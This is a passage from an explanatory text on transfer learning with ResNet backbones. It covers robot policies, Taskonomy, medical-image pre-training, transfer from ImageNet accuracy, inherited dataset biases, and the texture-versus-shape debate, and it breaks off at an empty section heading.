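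A fine-tuned ResNet can outperform a method that uses frozen features from a newer model. *Promptable Animal Pose Tracking Across Species* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned ResNet-50 placed 98.2% of points correctly at a loose tolerance and 94.1% at a strict one. A new tracking method scored 91.8% and 74.0% with frozen features from DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained without labels, and 99.1% and 94.7% with a different set of frozen features. The new method also receives the marked body parts from a reference frame, so its best result doesn't show that its features are better than ResNet-50's.

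### Robot policies

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images into movements. Many policies for robot arms learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and ResNet-18 is a common backbone for them because it is small and fast. ACT, an imitation method from 2023, skips average pooling and keeps the whole final feature map. A 480 × 640 pixel image becomes 15 × 20 positions with 512 channels each, and a transformer processes all 300 positions.

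Diffusion Policy, another method from 2023, replaces average pooling with a spatial softmax. If a(i, j) is a channel's value at row i and column j, the operation computes

p(i, j) = exp(a(i, j)) / Σ exp(a), position = Σ p(i, j) · (i, j),

where both sums run over the whole map. The result is an average position that gives the most weight to the strongest responses. If a channel responds to the handle of a cup, its two output numbers show roughly where the handle is. Aharon and colleagues use the same kind of average to turn their maps of body parts into coordinates.

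ACT fine-tunes an ImageNet checkpoint, while Diffusion Policy normally trains its ResNet-18 from random weights. Diffusion Policy also reports a comparison on a simulated task, in which frozen ImageNet ResNets did worse than ones trained from scratch, and ones fine-tuned with a small learning rate did about as well. For a policy with an ordinary ImageNet checkpoint, fine-tuning is therefore safer than freezing. Frozen features can still work if the pre-training is closer to the task. R3M, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on videos of people doing everyday activities, beat training from scratch in its developers' tests even though its weights stayed frozen.

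Newer robot models that follow written instructions mostly use vision transformers. For example, π0.5, released by Physical Intelligence in 2025, takes its vision encoder from PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text. Some recent detectors also use vision transformers, including RF-DETR, another 2025 model, which builds on the vision transformer DINOv2. A ResNet's four stages provide feature maps at different resolutions, but a standard vision transformer keeps one resolution throughout, so designers who want a feature pyramid have to make the finer and coarser maps themselves.

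## What happens when the new task is far from ImageNet

A target task can be far from ImageNet in two ways. The images may be familiar while the question about them is new, as when a network has to estimate the distance to each wall in a photograph of a kitchen. The small gains on cars and aircraft were a mild case of this. In other tasks, the images themselves look unlike ordinary photographs, as X-rays and radar scans do. The two kinds of distance often occur together. For example, when Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet into man-made and natural classes, they changed both the labels and the look of the images.

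### A new question about the same images

*Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) varied the task but kept the images the same. The researchers assembled 4 million images of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings, each labelled for 26 tasks. Some tasks concern geometry, such as estimating the distance to each point (depth) or the direction each surface faces (its surface normal). Others concern two-dimensional patterns, such as edges, or meaning, such as naming objects and types of room. The researchers computed many of the labels from 3D models of the buildings, but took the object and room labels from the predictions of existing networks, including one trained on ImageNet.

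They then measured how well the features for each task served the others:

1. For each task, they trained a network on 120,000 of the images. Every network had a ResNet-50 backbone without average pooling, so its output was a map of 16 by 16 positions, which one more convolution reduced to eight channels.
2. They froze the backbone and trained a small network of two convolutional layers to solve a different task from its features, using 16,000 images.
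3. They repeated this for every pair of source and target, and for many combinations of several sources.

The second network was small because a large one with plenty of data could learn the new task from almost any features, so its success would reveal little about the source task. Linear probes are linear for the same reason. In all, the researchers trained about 3,000 of these transfer networks, which took 47,886 GPU hours.

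Scoring the pairs was awkward because an error in depth and an error in naming a room have different units. Zamir and colleagues therefore ran a tournament between the sources for each target. For sources i and j, they computed

w_ij = (share of test images where i does better) / (share where j does better),

and took the principal eigenvector of the matrix W, scaled to sum to 1, as the sources' scores. Suppose depth features beat edge features on 75% of the images, edge features beat colour features on 75%, and depth features beat colour features on 90%. The ratios are 3, 3 and 9, and the scores are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. The method ignores margins, so a source that wins narrowly on most images scores as well as one that wins easily on the same number.

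Related tasks generally helped each other, but not always in the expected direction. Features trained to predict surface normals transferred better to depth than depth features did to normals, even though normals can be calculated from a depth map. Features trained on reshading, which means predicting how a scene would look with a single lamp at the camera, also transferred well to normals. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which others they helped, they got four clusters: 2D patterns, 3D structure, simple geometric quantities such as camera movement, and meaning. ImageNet classification is a task about meaning, so its features should be better suited to recognizing the type of room in an image than to estimating the room's dimensions.

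Choosing sources this way let the researchers solve ten tasks with about a third of the labelled data and nearly the same performance. The chosen sources also beat ImageNet features on new tasks, but the comparison was unfair. The ImageNet features came from a late layer of the eight-layer network of 2012, where the map of positions is already lost, and that network had never trained on the indoor images. An ImageNet ResNet-50 with its feature maps intact might have done much better.

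The rankings seem to hold beyond this set of buildings. Zamir and colleagues ranked the sources by how well they worked for object and scene classification, then fine-tuned the same networks on other datasets. The rank correlation was 0.82 on ImageNet and 0.86 on Places, a collection of scene photographs. They also found that transferring through an intermediate task, from A to B and then to C, almost never beat transferring from A to C directly.

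Few users could repeat the experiment for their own task. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) describes a shortcut that compares the feature maps of already trained networks instead of training every transfer. According to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this reduces the work by orders of magnitude. But similarity scores can mislead, as CKA did in the leaf example, so testing the candidates directly is safer when there are only a few.

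### Retinas and chest X-rays

Medical imaging is the best-studied case of images unlike ImageNet's. An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, whereas a doctor examining a retina looks for tiny red dots, an early sign of diabetic damage. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested how much ImageNet weights help with such images. They trained ResNet-50 and several other networks, starting from either ImageNet or random weights, on about 250,000 retinal photographs and on 223,000 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection.

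AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random diseased image than to a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. On retinal images, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 96.7% with ImageNet weights and 96.4% without them. On chest X-rays, ImageNet weights raised its AUC for two of the five conditions and lowered it for three. All five differences were about one percentage point or less and within the variation between training runs.

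Much smaller networks did nearly as well as ResNet-50. One plain network with 1.1 million weights, about a twentieth as many, reached 95.8% on retinal images with or without pre-training, although it was far worse on ImageNet.

Most hospitals don't have 250,000 labelled images, so Raghu and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on smaller samples of the retina data. They added a third initialization, drawing each layer's weights at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that layer's ImageNet weights. This keeps the scale of the weights but destroys the features. The table gives AUC in per cent.

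| Retina training images | Standard random weights | Random weights at ImageNet scale | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | – | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, the right scale alone gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points that the ImageNet weights added, and it sped up training considerably. This supports the suspicion, raised by the experiments on shuffled images, that pre-trained weights help partly by letting signals pass through the network well.

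Raghu and colleagues attribute the gap at 5,000 images to ResNet-50's size. A plain network with a third as many weights scored 93.6% when trained from scratch on the same images and gained only 0.3 points from pre-training. The pre-trained ResNet-50 was still the most accurate network they tested with 5,000 images.

They also tested which layers matter by copying ImageNet weights into only the first part of ResNet-50. Copying the first layer alone gave the largest single reduction in training time. When they copied everything up to the end of stage 2 and halved the channels in the later stages, the network trained as quickly and performed as well as one with all the ImageNet weights. Replacing the first layer's learned filters with striped patterns computed from a formula preserved all of that layer's benefit.

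A comparison of features gave a similar result. Two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights had a similarity of 0.87 at the first layer, compared with 0.65 for two networks trained from different random weights. By stage 4, the figures were 0.31 and 0.28. However, the first layer of ResNet-50 changed little during training even when it started from random weights. Some of the similarity may therefore exist only because those weights barely changed in training, not because the features were useful.

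### When the features themselves matter

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, replied that *Transfusion* had mostly studied an untypical case. They tested the same three ways to start on five medical datasets of different sizes, with five training runs for each. They also estimated how far each dataset is from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. An Inception network computes features for the images in both datasets, and

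FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean feature vectors, C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The distance is 0 if both datasets have the same mean and covariance.

The table shows their results for ResNet-50. The score is AUC except for retinas and skin lesions. The retina score measures agreement with doctors' grades and penalises large disagreements most. The skin lesion score is recall, the share of cases in a class that the network finds.

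| Dataset | Images | FID from ImageNet | Standard random weights | Random weights at ImageNet scale | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 3,662 | 160 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| Skin lesions | 25,333 | 141 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

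On the two largest datasets, ImageNet weights added almost nothing beyond the benefit of their scale, consistent with Raghu and colleagues' findings. On the three smaller ones, removing the learned features eliminated most of the gain. For skin lesions, weights with the same scale but without the features did slightly worse than an ordinary random initialization.

Matsoukas and colleagues also disagree that only the early layers are useful. They copied ImageNet weights into the first few blocks and initialized the rest randomly at the same scale. On small datasets, performance rose steadily as they copied more blocks, so the late ones helped too. Copying more blocks hardly changed performance on large datasets. The partial-copying experiments in *Transfusion* used the large retina dataset and mainly measured training speed, so both sets of results can be right.

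### Pre-training on medical images instead

If distance from ImageNet is the problem, pre-training on medical images should help. In *RadImageNet*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a pre-training dataset of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images from 131,872 patients. Radiologists had labelled the images with findings, which the researchers sorted into 165 classes. The researchers trained ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks on this dataset from scratch, then compared them on eight tasks with versions pre-trained on ImageNet. The table shows how much higher the average AUC was with RadImageNet weights.

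| Target task | Images | Gain in AUC (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | 349 | 9.4 | 2.6 to 16.2 |
| Breast masses, ultrasound | 780 | 4.0 | −0.6 to 8.7 |
| Torn knee ligaments, MRI | about 1,020 | 4.8 | 1.7 to 8.8 |
| Torn menisci, MRI | 4,201 | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
| COVID-19 or not, CT | 9,050 | 6.1 | 2.2 to 10.0 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 26,685 | 1.9 | −0.2 to 4.0 |
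| COVID-19 or other pneumonia, CT | 58,766 | 1.7 | −1.4 to 4.7 |
| Bleeding in the head, CT | 573,614 | 0.9 | −1.7 to 3.4 |

The gains were largest on small datasets, but half of the intervals include zero. Each figure is also an average over 24 settings (four networks, each trained in six ways), and 16 of those settings kept most or all of the backbone frozen. Mei and colleagues found that training every layer consistently worked best, so the averages mostly reflect settings that a careful user would avoid. The advantage could be much smaller for someone who trains every layer, since fine-tuning usually narrows the gap between checkpoints.

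ImageNet weights did better in a more recent comparison that fine-tuned every layer. In *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026) compared them with weights from RadImageNet and from RadiologyNET, a set of 1.9 million medical images that software had sorted into 36 groups. The target tasks were lung cancer on CT (944 images), brain tumours on MRI (6,000) and broken bones on X-rays (about 4,000). Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. With ResNet-50, the ImageNet weights had the best average F1 on all three tasks over ten runs. Half of the RadImageNet images are MRI scans, but the RadImageNet weights scored 0.974 on brain tumours, compared with 0.989 for ImageNet.

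The best weights depended on the architecture. RadiologyNET weights did best on lung CT for three of the five networks tested. With DenseNet121, another convolutional network, training from RadImageNet weights failed in nine of ten runs on brain tumours, which suggests that the weights and training settings were poorly matched. Kršul and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and adjusted the brightness of all images to ImageNet's averages, which may have favoured the ImageNet weights. But they cite a replication of the RadImageNet experiments in which ImageNet weights did better on most tasks.

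"Medical images" may be too broad a category. In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) took a small vision transformer with ImageNet weights and trained it further, without labels, on 100,000 images of one kind. He then fine-tuned it to detect disease in chest X-rays from one American source and tested it on other X-rays from that source and from Hanoi. The table gives average AUC in per cent, with ResNet-50 for comparison.

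| Network and starting weights | Same source | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 75.1 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.3 | 85.2 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 77.8 | 80.7 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then chest X-rays | 80.4 | 91.4 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then retina scans | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then chest CT | 76.1 | 77.0 |

Extra training on chest X-rays from a different source helped, most of all on the images from Hanoi. Extra training on chest CT made the transformer worse. CT shows the same organs, but in cross-section, so the images look quite different from X-rays. Krones suggests that the network may also have forgotten useful ImageNet features. He didn't try the same thing with ResNet-50, which matched the best transformer in the table on images from the original source but not on those from Hanoi.

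Chest X-ray training that started from ImageNet weights also did better on the original source than training from random weights, by 0.7 points without labels and 7.2 with them. Training on images closer to the new task can therefore be a useful intermediate step. In *Taskonomy*, by contrast, an intermediate task on the same images gained almost nothing.

### Tissue slides and radar images

Comparing networks with the same architecture and training method isolates the effect of the source images. *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues, 2026) includes two ResNet-50s trained with SwAV for 200 passes, one on ImageNet and the other on microscope slides of tissue. The researchers flipped, cropped or recoloured images of colon tissue and measured how far the features moved, as a fraction of the average distance between the features of two unrelated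 images.

The features of the ImageNet network changed more when the colours were altered and when the images were turned upside down. The sensitivity to orientation makes sense, because photographs usually have a right way up, unlike tissue on a slide. The sensitivity to colour could cause problems in practice, since scanners in different laboratories reproduce colours slightly differently. But the networks may have been trained with different distortions as well as different images. The study also didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, so it doesn't show which network's features are more useful.

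Satellite images can be close to ImageNet or far from it, depending on the sensor. An ordinary satellite camera records light, so its pictures contain the same kinds of edges and patches of colour as other photographs. Radar satellites record reflected radio waves instead. *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition* (Huang, Pan and Lei, 2019) describes a disagreement over whether features learned from photographs help with radar images. One group had taken a network trained on photographs and fine-tuned it to detect ships in radar images, while another thought the two kinds of image were too different for even the network's early layers to be reused.

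Huang and colleagues used the layer-copying method of Yosinski and colleagues to test transfer to radar images of ships. They concluded that the usual rules about transfer between photographs don't fully apply to radar. They propose training on a series of sources, each more similar to the target than the last. They also released a network trained on radar images of land, which they found transferred well to vehicles and ships.

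### Whether better ImageNet networks help in practice

Kornblith and colleagues found a nearly perfect correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy, but all 12 of their target datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the test on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracy from 57% to 83%, and searched widely for good settings for each. The table covers only the networks above 70%, which excludes the oldest and smallest designs. The slope is the average gain on the target, scored from 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet.

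| Target task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Even with 19 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so none of these correlations is significant. The results suggest that choosing a backbone for a few extra points on ImageNet is often a waste of effort. They aren't evidence against pre-training itself, because all the networks started from ImageNet weights.

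The cassava task is much like the pathologist's. Its photographs came from an inexpensive camera, and experts labelled each plant as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The winner of a public competition on this dataset reported 89.5% accuracy with EfficientNet-B4, 89.4% with the much smaller MobileNet and 88.8% with a vision transformer. Combining the three raised accuracy to 91.3%, a larger gain than switching from the worst of them to the best.

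A flat slope can mean that a task is too easy to separate the better networks. This is probably true of the satellite images, on which every network above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5%. It isn't true of the eye disease task, where stronger changes to the images' colour and shape during training raised the score by about 0.03 on a scale that ends at 1. With larger images and extra training data as well, ResNet-50 reached 0.896, the same as a newer network and slightly above ResNet-152. The winning entry in that competition reached 0.936, so there was still room to improve.

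Fang and colleagues suspect that images from outside the web behave differently, and their six datasets are further from ImageNet, as measured by FID, than the 12 older ones. When they ran CIFAR-10, one of the older datasets, through their own procedure, they again found a strong correlation, so the procedure didn't cause the difference. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the protein images look nothing like photographs but had the steepest slope, while the cassava photographs look fairly ordinary and had a slope of almost zero.

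For every task except satellite images, ImageNet accuracy combined with a network's average accuracy on the other practical datasets predicted its performance better than ImageNet accuracy alone. Someone choosing a backbone for leaf images could therefore learn more from results on camera-trap and eye-disease images than from an ImageNet ranking.

The choice of backbone can also matter less than where the new images come from. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026) trained ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer on 4,000 images of the digestive tract. ResNet-50 reached 92.1% accuracy and the transformer 91.7%, but both fell to between 78% and 80% on images from another collection.

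### Predicting the benefit from size and distance

Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps more when the target dataset is small and when it is close to ImageNet. The evidence about size is strong, because Raghu and colleagues varied it while using the same kind of images. ImageNet weights added 2.4 points of AUC with 5,000 retina photographs, 1.5 with 10,000, 0.4 with 50,000 and 0.1 with 100,000.

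The evidence about distance is weaker. Of the five medical datasets, the two largest are also the two furthest from ImageNet, so either property could explain their small gains. Skin lesions best support an effect of distance, because they are the closest to ImageNet and gained the most, even though that dataset is larger than the retina and mammogram datasets. But the scores aren't directly comparable across datasets. An alternative measure is how much of the gap between a random start and a perfect score the ImageNet weights closed. By that measure, mammograms gained the most, at 47%, followed by skin lesions at 39%, retinas at 28%, lymph nodes at 23% and chest X-rays at 2%. If size or distance determined the gain, lymph nodes should have come last, because that dataset is both the largest and the most distant.

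Another limitation of FID is that it compares images without their labels, so it can't explain why pre-training helped so little on cars. The number of images can also be misleading when each image has several labelled objects, as in COCO.

The gain from pre-training also depends on the network and the length of training. In experiments on chest X-rays by Matsoukas and colleagues, ImageNet weights raised the AUC of ResNet-50 by only 0.004, but that of a vision transformer of similar size by 0.052. Krones found a gain of about 0.05 for ResNet-50 with about 75,000 chest X-rays, but he stopped training after 30 passes through the data, which may have been too few for the randomly initialised network to catch up.

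The pathologist has only 2,000 photographs, and they look much like other photographs, so both parts of the rule favour starting from ImageNet. A checkpoint trained on other plants might be better still, but the medical results are a reason not to assume so. If she finds one, she should fine-tune both it and the ImageNet checkpoint on the same leaf photographs, then compare them on photographs from an orchard that is in neither model's training data.

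## Flaws that users inherit

If the pathologist's program fails on leaves from a new orchard, the cause may be in her photographs or in the checkpoint. ImageNet networks learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but aren't part of what the label means. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most ImageNet photographs of a tench show an angler holding the fish. Hands are therefore good evidence for the class. A network that relies on such a pattern is biased, and the bias can survive when someone reuses the network for another task.

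### How a bias survives clean target data

Training leaves weights unchanged in directions that the training data lack. Kumar and colleagues used this to explain how fine-tuning damages good features, but it can also preserve bad ones. Suppose a logistic regression classifier scores each leaf for disease as x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ measures brown spotting and x₂ the presence of a yellow tag. If no target photograph has a tag, fine-tuning leaves the weight of 3 unchanged, apart from a slow decline if the user penalises large weights. A healthy leaf with a tag then scores 3, and the program reports disease with 95% confidence.

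In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether real networks pass on biases when they are adapted to new tasks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet-1k, left the labels unchanged and trained a ResNet-18. They then adapted it to other datasets, none of which contained the square. They measured the share of correctly classified test images that the network got wrong once a square was added. A square can also confuse an unbiased network by hiding part of the object, so they compared the results with those of a network trained on the original ImageNet.

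When the researchers froze the backbone and trained only a new head, the network with the planted bias was more sensitive to the square on every target dataset. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The bias transferred even when few source images had the square, and adding squares to more of them didn't consistently strengthen the transfer. ResNet-18 may be unusually susceptible, however. All the other architectures the researchers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were less affected by the planted bias.

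The researchers next put squares in the target data too, spread evenly over the classes so that they did not predict the class. Some of the bias remained with a frozen backbone, but it disappeared with full fine-tuning, presumably because the network now had examples showing that the square was irrelevant and could change the features that responded to it.

### Biases that nobody planted

Real biases are subtler than a yellow square, so Salman and colleagues also used ordinary photographs. They trained a network to tell dogs from cats, using images in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then adapted it using 485 photographs of each animal, none showing people. The final network was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether the researchers froze the backbone or fine-tuned the whole network.

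In another experiment, networks classified faces as young or old. The source data had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The target sets had equal numbers of young and old faces, and were 0%, 20% or 50% men. In every case, even with full fine-tuning, the network that started from the skewed source was more sensitive to gender than one that started from a balanced source.

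These two source datasets were small, and the source and target tasks were the same, which probably makes a bias easier to pass on than it would be from a general checkpoint. The test that used unmodified ImageNet is therefore the most relevant to someone who downloads a ResNet. ImageNet networks associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence" and a round yellow shape with "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues laid these patterns over test images from CIFAR-10, which has neither class. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still predicted the ten classes fairly evenly, but networks pre-trained on ImageNet predicted some classes far too often, again with both frozen and fine-tuned backbones. The researchers found similar effects on datasets of birds, flowers, food, scenes and aircraft.

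The overlays show a sensitivity but don't measure how often it causes mistakes on ordinary photographs. The pathologist can run a similar test. If growers in some orchards hang round yellow tags on their trees, she can paste tags onto photographs of healthy leaves and count how many diagnoses change.

### Overwriting a bias with target data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) report in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that users can correct much of an inherited bias by choosing fine-tuning data for that purpose. One of their pre-trained ResNet-50 networks had learned to classify faces by gender, which made its features strongly gendered. Three others, used as controls, had learned to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. The researchers fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 photographs to detect 11 other attributes, such as earrings, and compared the false positive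 rates for women and men.

After fine-tuning, the gendered network was more biased than the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes. The bias persisted more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data and when it was harder to see than gender. More target data reduced the difference in bias between the gendered and control networks. They became about equally biased with 512 photographs for earrings, but only with about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

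In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. A network pre-trained with the contrastive method MoCo detected the bags well but wrongly reported them in men far more often than in women. The table shows the gap in false positive rates when the researchers then raised the share of women in the fine-tuning data but kept it at 20% in the test data. A gap of 46 points means the rate was 46 percentage points higher for men.

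| Women among people with the attribute | AUC, new photographs collected | Gap (points) | AUC, existing photographs reweighted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Collecting new photographs worked better, but giving more weight to existing ones cost nothing and removed well over half of the gap.

A checkpoint can also be biased by what its source data leaves out. ImageNet photographs come mostly from richer countries, where soap, for example, is more likely to come in a pump bottle than as a bar. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks on 128 images, about 13 from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world, and the rest from COCO. They then tested how well the networks recognised objects in Dollar Street. A network pre-trained on GeoDE, a geographically diverse dataset,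 had the right object among its five best guesses for 13.1% of the test images, compared with 8.4% for one pre-trained on ImageNet. Doubling the number of Dollar Street images to about 26 raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%, a larger gain than pre-training on GeoDE gave, although accuracy was still very low.

Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. That fits the results for the yellow square, but the biases about people and gender also remained after full fine-tuning. The content of the target data seems to explain more of the difference. A network can't learn to ignore people or tennis balls from target photographs that don't contain them. The results for faces are harder to explain, because some bias remained even when the target set had equal numbers of men and women and so contained the necessary evidence.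 Balanced data therefore reduce an inherited bias but may not remove it, and the user has to guess what the bias is before collecting them.

### Whether ResNets prefer texture to shape

The best-known claim about what ImageNet networks rely on comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to assign each image to one of 16 categories. The score was

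shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

which ignores answers that matched neither cue. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. Three older networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

A network can evidently classify ImageNet images fairly well from small details. A modified ResNet-50 that combined evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without using their arrangement, had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images. To force a network to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. They trained ResNet-50 on the repainted images alone, on both versions together, or on both versions before fine-tuning it on the originals.

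They also used each network as the backbone of an object detector and argued that shape-based features are better for detection. Kirichenko and colleagues later measured the shape preference of the same four kinds of network, which lets us check that argument. The detection score is average precision on PASCAL VOC at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Training images | Shape preference (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection score |
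|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 81.4 | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then original | 20.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 |

A network's preference between conflicting cues is a poor guide to how useful its features are. The best detector had the lowest shape preference, and the network with by far the highest was no better for detection than the standard one. Combining repainted images with the originals did improve the features, perhaps as a form of augmentation.

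### Removing one cue at a time

The conflict test may also misjudge what the networks rely on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) list several problems with it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The transferred "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline, and it covers the background as well as the object, so the images contain more texture than shape. Participants in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouette icons for each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds, reporting that removing the background texture consistently raised shape preference across 86 networks.

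Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into 9 blocks and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they used 36 blocks, each about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and they removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained for 20 people and for ResNet-50s trained with either a basic or a modern recipe.

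| Cue disrupted | People | ResNet-50, basic recipe | ResNet-50, modern recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 |
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 |

The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape rather than texture. However, the treatments weren't equally strong. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of an image's texture, while shuffling 36 blocks left less than a fifth of its shape. This imbalance must explain some of the difference between 27.6% and 79.5%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between blocks, which could themselves confuse a network.

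People and networks saw the same altered images, so comparing them avoids the problem of unequal treatments. The basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did when any one cue was missing, including texture. It seems to need all the cues together, whereas people can manage when one is missing. The modern training recipe brought it closer to people on all four cues, though its augmentation may have included changes similar to those in the test.

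A third test puts ResNet-50 near the middle. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%. This problem affects the original images, where convolutional networks that could choose any ImageNet class identified the shape in only 4% of images and the texture in 21%.

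Kim and colleagues therefore made 6,000 images, each of pure shape or pure texture, and checked that people could recognise them. They scored each network by how high it ranked the correct class. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on these images, so the network used the two cues about equally. In the conflict test, texture's share was 0.77. But the shape images came from classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the texture images from classes with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, so a different choice of classes could have moved the balance either way.

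All three tests are compatible with a network that recognises objects mostly from details smaller than the whole object. Whether those details count as texture or local shape depends partly on the definition. Identifying leaf diseases depends on such details, so relying on them may not be a flaw for that task. The target data also influence which cues a network uses. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on other kinds of images, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images more on texture.

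### When the flaw is only in the head

A network can have good features and still give biased answers, because the head sets the weight of each feature. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds and measured its accuracy for each combination of bird and background. In one version of the experiment, accuracy in the worst group was 73.8%. The same network reached 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

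A network trained on data in which every bird matched its background scored 38.4% in the worst group, which is worse than guessing, but 94% when the birds were shown on a grey background. The backbone had learned to recognise the birds even though the background perfectly predicted their type during training.

Their remedy, called deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train or fine-tune the network in the usual way.
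2. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, for instance as many waterbirds on land as on water.
3. Discard the head and fit a new linear classifier to the frozen features of the balanced set, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped with the common cases. In recognising blond hair, where few of the blond people were men, accuracy in the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. More complicated methods that retrain the whole network did about equally well.

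The method, which can only use the features that the backbone provides, worked less well on texture. Training a new head for an ImageNet ResNet-50 on the repainted images raised its shape preference from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. The new head also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%.

### Where retraining the head falls short

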